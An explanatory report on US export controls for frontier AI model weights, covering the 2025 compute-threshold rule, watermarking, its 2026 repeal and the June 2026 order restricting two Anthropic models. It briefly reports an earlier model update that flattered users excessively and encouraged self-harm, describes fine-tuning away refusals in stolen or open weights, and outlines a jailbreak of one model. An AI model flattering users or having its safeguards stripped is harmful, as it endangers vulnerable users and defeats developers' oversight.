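# Export controls on the weights of frontier AI models, and whether they can be enforced

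## Background: model weights, export licences and watermarks

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, stored as a file that its holder can copy and run. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts how the United States has extended its export controls to AI since 2022, first to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, then to the weights of the most advanced closed models, and then to access to the models themselves. It has since withdrawn the controls on weights and access. The control on weights dated from January 2025 and ended with a November 2026 rule, described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department ordered the control on access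 in a June 2026 letter to the developer Anthropic, and it lasted less than three weeks, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The statute behind these measures, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), remains in force, so a later administration could bring the controls back. Customs officers can use inspections and shipping papers to enforce a licence requirement for a jet engine, but someone can send a copy of a model's weights abroad over a network connection without moving the original. To help trace stolen models, researchers have developed watermarks, which are hidden marks that let an owner recognise a copy. These might supply some of the evidence that a customs inspection would otherwise provide.

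### The file and the hosted service

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its architecture determines what the operations are and how they connect. Training runs large quantities of data through the program and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others, until the output becomes useful. Without the weights, the output is meaningless. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items), created the American control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The *Framework* explains that weights are worth guarding because architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while producing a new set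 of frontier weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Someone who obtains the weights file can use the model without having to train it.

Most people who use a closed-weight model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), and the developer runs the model on machines it controls. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its terms of use, and patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone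 can download. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

A person who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers often run filters alongside a model to block harmful requests and answers, but a person running the weights on their own computers can leave the filters out. Refusals trained into the model take a little more work to remove, but fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can do it. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to remove refusals. Developers chose to publish those models, but a thief who takes a closed-weight model can remove its safeguards in the same ways if he has the hardware to run it.

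Governments care about model weights mainly for security reasons. In the 2025 rule, BIS relied on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support powerful offensive cyber operations, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. BIS had already justified its 2022 chip controls by arguing that foreign militaries would use AI to make faster and more accurate decisions and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. For weights, it added that a terrorist organisation that once obtained the file could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that after a single diversion it would be hard to stop copies from spreading. BIS placed no new restriction on API access because it wanted foreign users to benefit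 from the models while the files stayed in secure places.

Controlling the export of a model's weights achieves little if rivals can get a comparable model elsewhere or train one themselves. BIS conceded that controls on less powerful models would be pointless, because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents. The argument for controlling frontier weights therefore rested on government experts' forecast about the next generation of models, and on the chip controls. A country that could not buy enough advanced chips could not train its own weights, so stealing them was the obvious way around the chip controls.

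### How an export licence works

In the United States, BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. According to BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may export without a licence unless the EAR require one. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts an exporter has to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

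Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the item and its destination. The exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination on the Country Chart. An "X" in the relevant cell means that the export needs a licence, unless one of the listed exceptions applies. If none does, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the application. Most of this process takes place before BIS is involved, since exporters may classify their own items and are responsible for any mistakes.

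Restrictions on end users and end uses reach further than the list. They can apply to any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the list, if the exporter knows that the item is going to a prohibited recipient or will be used for a prohibited purpose such as a chemical weapons programme. BIS may also inform a company in writing that a particular transaction needs a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June 2026 order took this form. The EAR also prohibit anyone from buying, storing, using or passing on an item subject to them while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. This prohibition matters for anything that people can copy, because on its face it could cover the second and third holders of a smuggled file as well as the person who first sent it.

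BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including by upload. It also covers some releases within the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its own office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, but it still applies to many foreign engineers on work visas. It does not cover the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Classification therefore matters to an AI laboratory, because weights are neither ordinary source code nor quite a compiled program. BIS treated them as technology in the 2025 rule.

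Other countries mostly base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common controls on arms and dual-use goods, but its categories fit AI badly. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that a model may count as software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, or as technology if the item needs the model to reach its performance. A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably meet one of these tests. A general-purpose model has no such tie to a listed item, though an army might find it just as useful. Catch-all controls can cover unlisted models, but only where the exporter is supplying a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

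Most systems also exclude whatever is already public. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on an open website is enough. Open-weight models are therefore not subject to the EAR, as the 2025 rule confirmed. However, some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do certain files that a machine tool can read to make a gun.

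### Three kinds of mark

A weight watermark is a signal that a developer places in a model's weights to recognise copies of those weights. A developer that suspects a rival is running its model can look for the signal in the suspect weights or, with some designs, in the suspect model's responses.

A fingerprint is any feature of a model, natural or planted, that helps to test whether another model derives from it, including through later fine-tuning. It may be a pattern that training happened to leave in the weights, or a secret question that only the original and models derived from it answer in a particular way. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes fingerprints of the second kind.

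An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the text or images a model generates. In one well-known scheme, the software makes the model favour a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary, and a detector with the key counts how often those words appear. A watermark can show that a text came from a particular model, but not where the model's weights are stored.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classes weight watermarks as "invasive" fingerprints and notes that some methods train an output pattern into the weights. If the software that runs the model adds the pattern instead, anyone with the file can switch it off as easily as a filter. The useful marks for a stolen file are therefore the weight watermark and the fingerprint. An output watermark matters more in distillation,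 where someone trains a new model on another model's answers without using its weights.

A determined opponent can defeat any of these marks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can circumvent methods for tracing models, but that the methods are still informative in many cases. That may be enough for a researcher mapping where models spread, but a prosecutor needs stronger evidence.

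### Why a mark and a control might need each other

A watermark only identifies a model. If a company abroad runs a stolen model and the model's owner finds the watermark, the discovery does not by itself penalize the company or stop the model from working.

An export control penalises sending model weights abroad without a licence, but it provides no way to show that the weights on a foreign server are the controlled ones and not the product of someone else's training run. Brockmann points out that electronic transfers of software and technology are much less visible to the authorities than shipments, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics to detect and prove violations.

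Combining export controls with watermarks might make up for what each lacks. The control would make unlicensed copying an offence, and the watermark would make the offence provable by showing that a file is a copy. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) supports half of this argument, warning that even robust watermarks may go unused without legal mandates and institutional enforcement. But its proposals concern benchmarks and audits for watermarking systems, not smuggled weights, and a duty to watermark is different from a penalty for export.

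*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects and much less well on software. It cites the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because code is so easy to copy. On this view, weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, and governments should regulate hardware instead. The comparison is persuasive for open-weight models, the paper's subject, but weaker for closed models, because their developers have strong commercial reasons to keep the weights from spreading. As long as only a few well-guarded copies exist, a government has few places to watch.

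For a control on weights to end in a penalty, four links have to hold.

1. The law covers the item. A list entry, an end-use rule or a letter to the company must reach these particular weights and this particular transfer. Since November 2026 the American list has had no entry for weights as such.
2. Someone notices the transfer. That may be the developer, a cloud provider, an intelligence service or an employee who reports it.
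3. An investigator can attribute the copy, which means showing both that it came from the controlled model and through whose hands it passed. If every copy carries the same watermark, the mark helps only with the origin.
4. The state can punish the violator. A domestic company has money, staff and a licence to trade that a government can reach, and a foreign intelligence service has none of these within its jurisdiction.

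Enforcement fails if any link fails, so moderate weaknesses compound quickly. If each of the four links held in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones had held (an invented figure), only about a quarter of violations would end in punishment, since 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. A heavier fine would not change that share, and neither would a better watermark if nobody noticed the transfer.

In January 2024, according to Xu and colleagues, an anonymous user uploaded a large model from the French developer Mistral to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an internal model the company had supplied under early access, and that an employee of a business partner had made it public. The leak was easy to notice because the file was on a public website, and Mistral's admission established where it came from. But the first export control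 on weights was still a year away, so there was none to enforce. A state that steals weights for its own use would have no reason to post them, so even a control that clearly covered them could not be enforced until someone found the copy.

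## The American control on weights, from 2025 to its repeal in 2026

When the Mistral file appeared in January 2024, the American control list had no entry for model weights. BIS added one on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed the rule in November 2026, so in practice no exporter had to comply. The rule is still worth studying closely, because anyone who drafts a new control on weights will again have to decide which models to cover and which recipients to trust.

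### The threshold and how to count towards it

The new entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but not the architecture or the code. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or addition. Developers had to count the operations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and in all later training, including fine-tuning. They could leave out operations used to collect and prepare the data. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

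BIS also showed how to do the count. Take one layer of a neural network that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. To pass one item of data through the layer, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each item of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a training run over D items costs:

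C = 6 × N × D

For a language model, the items are tokens, the words and parts of words that software divides text into. The formula fits a "dense" model, which uses all its weights on every token. Other models use only a small share of their weights on each token, so they need far fewer operations. A model with a trillion weights that used 50 billion of them on each token would count roughly as a 50-billion-weight model.

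BIS foresaw one way around the threshold. A developer could train a very large model, have it write training data, and then train a smaller model on that data, which is a form of distillation. If more than 10% of the smaller model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the smaller model's total. If the larger model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. A model that took only 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train could therefore fall under the control if its developer had distilled it from an unpublished model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶. The rule still left gaps, because it did not count data that the developer had already published, or unpublished data used in 10% or less of the training operations.

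### Who could receive the weights

Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, but BIS made an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Such a company could receive weights without a licence, even at a site in a third country, if the site met certain security conditions and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. For companies with headquarters anywhere else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

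BIS looked at the parent company's headquarters because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo would have needed a licence, while an American company's data centre in Brazil could have used the exception. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) points out that the short list of eligible countries left out friendly ones such as Iceland and Israel, along with much of the European Union. A Polish bank would have faced the same presumption of denial as a company in Shanghai.

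Under the deemed-export rule, an American laboratory would also have needed licences for many of its foreign staff. BIS avoided this by exempting the permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 other places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a Californian laboratory could handle the weights without a licence, though sending them to China would still have been a violation. The exemption spared the laboratories much disruption, but the licensing system therefore did not screen the people best placed to copy the weights.

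BIS used a foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models trained abroad. Under such rules, the United States claims authority over goods made in other countries with American technology. BIS treated a data centre as a plant and its chips as major components. If the chips were on the American control list and subject to the EAR, so were any weights above the threshold that a developer trained on them, wherever the data centre stood. Further training on other chips did not free the weights from the control. An Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai on controlled chips would have needed an American licence to copy the weights to its own data centre in Dubai, and BIS would have reviewed its application under a presumption of denial.

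In principle, the distillation clause could also have applied to a foreign company that trained a small model on the answers of a large American one. But the company could hardly have done the required count, because it would not normally know how many operations the American developer had used.

### Secure storage and the cloud companies

AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, sets out the security conditions for storing weights abroad. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Operators had to protect the weights at the highest level for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and install mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering. Core server areas could have no windows, and data centres needed either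 a guard patrol around the clock or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time.

These conditions might have done more good than the licence requirement. A company that wanted to keep its exception would have had to make theft harder in advance, and BIS could have checked its records without catching a transfer in progress. BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions, but the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule eight months before that deadline.

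A separate provision dealt with cloud companies that train models for others. Suppose a foreign company's American subsidiary rents chips in Virginia. When training ends, the cloud company gives the weights to the subsidiary. They are still in the United States, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent within hours. BIS made this situation number 28 on its list of "red flags", circumstances that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. The red flag applied whenever the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 exempt places. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer did, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one.

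BIS warned that a cloud company that went ahead regardless could be aiding and abetting a violation. WilmerHale noted that the offence is one of strict liability, so the government would not have to prove intent. Mondaq read the new list entry and the red flag together as restricting the training of advanced models for Chinese customers in the cloud, which earlier chip rules had not clearly prohibited. This restriction was also one of the few parts of the rule that gave a duty to someone, other than the developer, who could see what was happening. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it can estimate whether a training run is likely to pass 10²⁶ operations.

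### The exclusions

BIS did not control published weights, however much computation was used to train them. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety, small companies could build products such as translation apps, and governments could examine them for dangers. BIS also believed that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Whether the government could restrict publication is partly a question of free speech.

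The second exclusion covered closed models made by training a published model further. Without it, a company that adapted an open-weight model for its own use might have needed a licence for the result. The list entry, which is the operative text, allowed additional training of up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a benchmark figure that BIS defined in the third exclusion, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, and WilmerHale's summary gives the two as 10²⁵ and 10%.

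The third exclusion applied to closed models that had fallen behind. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. It therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the strongest published model on widely used benchmarks. If T stands for that number, the effective threshold was whichever was larger:

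threshold = max(10²⁶, T)

T could rise when someone published a stronger model. BIS specified that T should not fall when training methods improved, so that an exempt model would not become controlled again. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS, on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they issued any, or on a formal classification request. The reach of the control thus depended partly on decisions that BIS did not make. A Chinese developer, for example, could have released some American closed models from the licence requirement by publishing a sufficiently strong model.

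### Three models classified

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens and keeps the weights private. Training takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. Suppose also that matching the strongest published model would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then still 10²⁶, so the model is controlled. If the developer had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the count would have been 9.6 × 10²⁵, and it could have exported the weights without a licence under this entry.

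Now suppose that the strongest published model also has 1 trillion weights and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A company downloads it, trains it on another 4 trillion tokens and keeps the result private. The additional training takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and brings the total to 1.14 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. The company needs a licence under one version of the second exclusion but not under the other.

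| Version | Limit on additional training | Limit in this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List entry (operative) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25%, whichever is higher | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Not controlled |
| BIS's introduction | 2 × 10²⁵ or 25%, whichever is higher | 2.25 × 10²⁵ | Controlled |
| WilmerHale's summary | 10²⁵ or 10%, whichever is higher | 10²⁵ | Controlled |

Few companies would have come near any of these limits. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/400 of what the list entry allowed.

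Finally, suppose that another developer publishes a much stronger model, and that matching it would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold rises to that figure, and the first model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, is no longer controlled, even though its weights are unchanged. If researchers later find a way to match the new open model with half the computation, the threshold does not fall. An investigator would need to know when someone exported the weights as well as how the developer trained them, since the same transfer could be a violation in March and lawful in April.

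### Whether training compute measures the danger

BIS used training compute as a proxy for its real concern, what models could do. Research showed that a model's performance depends largely on its size, the amount of training data and the training compute, and BIS said it would consider better measures if they became available. Developers set a compute budget before they start training, so they could tell in advance whether a model would need a licence. Benchmark scores come later and can depend on how hard the testers try.

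But compute tracks performance only while methods stay the same. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models had privately found ways to get more capability from the same computation. If such improvements halved the computation required each year (an invented rate), a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in January 2027, and a model trained with that amount would have fallen outside the rule. The adjustable part of the threshold could not have corrected for this, because it could only rise.

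Distillation makes the count even less reliable. The clause on generated data would have worked well for a developer that kept honest records of its own models, but badly against a company that hid the source of its training data, because the smaller model's weights don't show how many operations went into that data.

The count also left out most of the computation used to run a model. Developers can improve a model's answers by having it reason at length or make many attempts at a problem, so two people with identical weights may get very different results. The training count therefore understates what the weights can do for someone with plenty of chips. It may overstate what they can do for a thief with few chips, in which case the controls on chips also protect the weights. It is less clear whether the count covered reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at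 a task. The wording on generated data would probably have required developers to count the operations used to produce those attempts if they made up enough of the training.

Training compute was therefore a reasonable way to identify the most expensive models of early 2025, but as training methods improved, a fixed threshold would have become a worse guide to which models were dangerous. Anyone reviving the rule would need to lower the threshold regularly or add a test of what the models can do.

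A further problem for enforcement is that the weights file shows how many weights a model has, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. A file with a trillion weights might come from a run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations or one of 1.2 × 10²⁶. To prove that a copied file was a controlled item, a prosecutor would need the developer's training records and a way to link the file to them, which a weight watermark or a fingerprint could provide.

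### From non-enforcement to repeal

In May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS could formally rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The formal rescission took eighteen months. BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS had planned to rescind parts of the 2025 rule and later issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad.

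Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. In May 2026 the GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, because the 2025 rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, it found that the instruction not to enforce that rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it sent the company an individual letter, although ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations.

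An exporter who sent controlled weights abroad during those months was relying on a promise by officials, because the regulations still prohibited it. Experience with chips suggests that this can be risky. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Chinese companies rented advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres while the 2025 restrictions went unenforced and the older rules seemed to allow it. In November 2026, BIS said that a rule from October 2023 had prohibited the practice all along.

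The repeal came that same month, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises. BIS released the document in mid-November, and The National Law Review reported that it was scheduled to be published and take effect on 19 November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the 2025 rule "has never been enforced". The government had chosen not to enforce it, so the history gives no evidence either way on whether a control on weights can work.

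### What still applies to weights

American closed weights are still subject to the EAR, although their list entry is gone. An American developer may now be able to send them to a bank in Warsaw without a licence, but restrictions on end users and end uses still apply, as they do to other unlisted items. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on training. According to Mondaq, a company that supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider should treat the provider's training of models for Chinese customers as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses. If a foreign company trains a model for a Chinese customer and the model could support such uses, BIS may add the company to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

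The EAR may also require a US citizen to get a licence before helping a foreign military-intelligence service, even if the item involved is not subject to the EAR. This could apply to an American engineer who goes abroad to adapt a foreign model for such a service, even if the engineer takes no weights along.

These controls leave much uncovered. Under a catch-all control, the government generally has to show what the exporter knew about the recipient or the intended use, whereas under the 2025 rule it would have had to show that the weights were above the threshold and that the exporter had no licence or exception. Proving knowledge is difficult because a company can plausibly want a general-purpose model for ordinary business. An employee who copied frontier weights to a commercial company in China with no known military connection might break other laws without breaking an export control.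 The United States also lost its broadest claim over models trained abroad on American chips when the foreign direct product rule for weights was repealed.

To control a model, countries that follow the Wassenaar lists have to link it to a particular controlled item. In the SIPRI analysis, Brockmann notes that the Wassenaar definition of technical data includes "models, formulae, tables", so a trained model could conceivably qualify as technology, but states differ in how strictly they interpret the tests for that link.

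Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. A basic learning algorithm usually has too many uses to meet the test. Training data is better evidence, since someone has chosen and labelled it with a goal in mind, and the finished model may be better still. If a company trained a model on thousands of labelled images of one type of air-defence radar, an official could reasonably infer what the model was for. Arms manufacturers often prepare or commission their own data, which makes its purpose easier to identify, but a frontier language model offers few such clues.

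BIS's threshold would have caught frontier models but missed small military ones. Brockmann proposes adding entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or European Union control lists, and widening controls on military end use in high-risk destinations. He advises against controlling every widely applicable model because that would disrupt research and trade.

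## When the controlled model is a hosted service

The controls described so far apply to a file that someone sends abroad or hands to a foreigner. Most foreign users of a closed American model receive only its answers, sent from servers in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the capability then reaches another country while the technology stays in the United States. A government that wants to license such use has to decide whether the export is the weights file, the answer or access to the model.

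### The file, the answer or the access

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But if the weights never leave the developer's servers, controlling them does not affect ordinary customers. It mainly affects the developer's foreign employees, who may include the researchers best able to fix whatever worries the government.

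A model's answer can also be an export. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. For at least one type of military item, every model gave information that would probably be controlled under the separate American rules on arms exports. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so they could not confirm that the information was accurate.

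On this analysis, the exporter is the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability is strict, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. It also could not always rely on the exclusion for published information, because a model may combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving them to one user does not publish them.

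Applying this to millions of conversations is harder. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the rules for sharing it depend on the reader's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and disguise their location. Just Security therefore recommends that regulators concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and accept that some controlled answers will get through.

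Controlling access to a model removes the need to classify its answers. But it equates using a model with receiving it, and BIS had advised for years that using a cloud service was not an export. The Commerce Department departed from that advice in June 2026.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

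At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

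Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out on Mondaq. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other was a section of the EAR that allows BIS to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

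BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this letter was unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

### The disputed trigger

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets past its safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, which Rozenshtein reports, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

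Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller, a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

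These tests are the most detailed public evidence about the jailbreak, though they come from the company with the most to lose. The government published no comparable evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but that another part of the Commerce Department did such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

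The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Either concern would fit Lutnick's military-intelligence ground better than a jailbreak of the public model does.

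Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

Even if both sides had agreed on the facts, they might have disagreed about what justifies a control. Hoefer distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do from controlling it because it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's tests are a strong argument under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second. The second is easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover almost any frontier model. The Commerce Department never announced which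 approach it used.

### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order let American users keep using both models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers that evening because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why it is hard to identify foreign users. People sign up with an email address, and nobody asks for their nationality. They can hide their location with a virtual private network, a cheap service that routes traffic through another country. Knowing their location would not have been enough, since the order also covered a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office. Many people also use a model without an account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warns that business customers might have to screen their own employees if they had built the model into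 internal tools or automated agents that send it requests.

R Street concludes that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown suggests that a hosted model has one. By midnight one company, Anthropic, had cut off a service it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no customer had a copy to use instead. But Anthropic had no way to block foreigners without also blocking Americans, and it could not take back the answers the models had already given.

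### From partial exemption to withdrawal

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that runs alongside the model. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic said that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. More than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex could use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks" and on Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. The annex made compliance simple because Anthropic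 only had to identify the listed institutions, without checking their employees' nationality. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which had far too many users for such a list.

Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. The letter, which Miller quotes, clearly ended the licence requirement for exports of "the Mythos or Fable models", although S&P Global later described this as a partial reversal. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both, and it restored access the next day. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations, as it had since the model's release, and was working with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners.

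According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity involving its models, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### Whether the order exceeded the law

BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That reasoning fits Fable 5, whose users never saw its weights or code.

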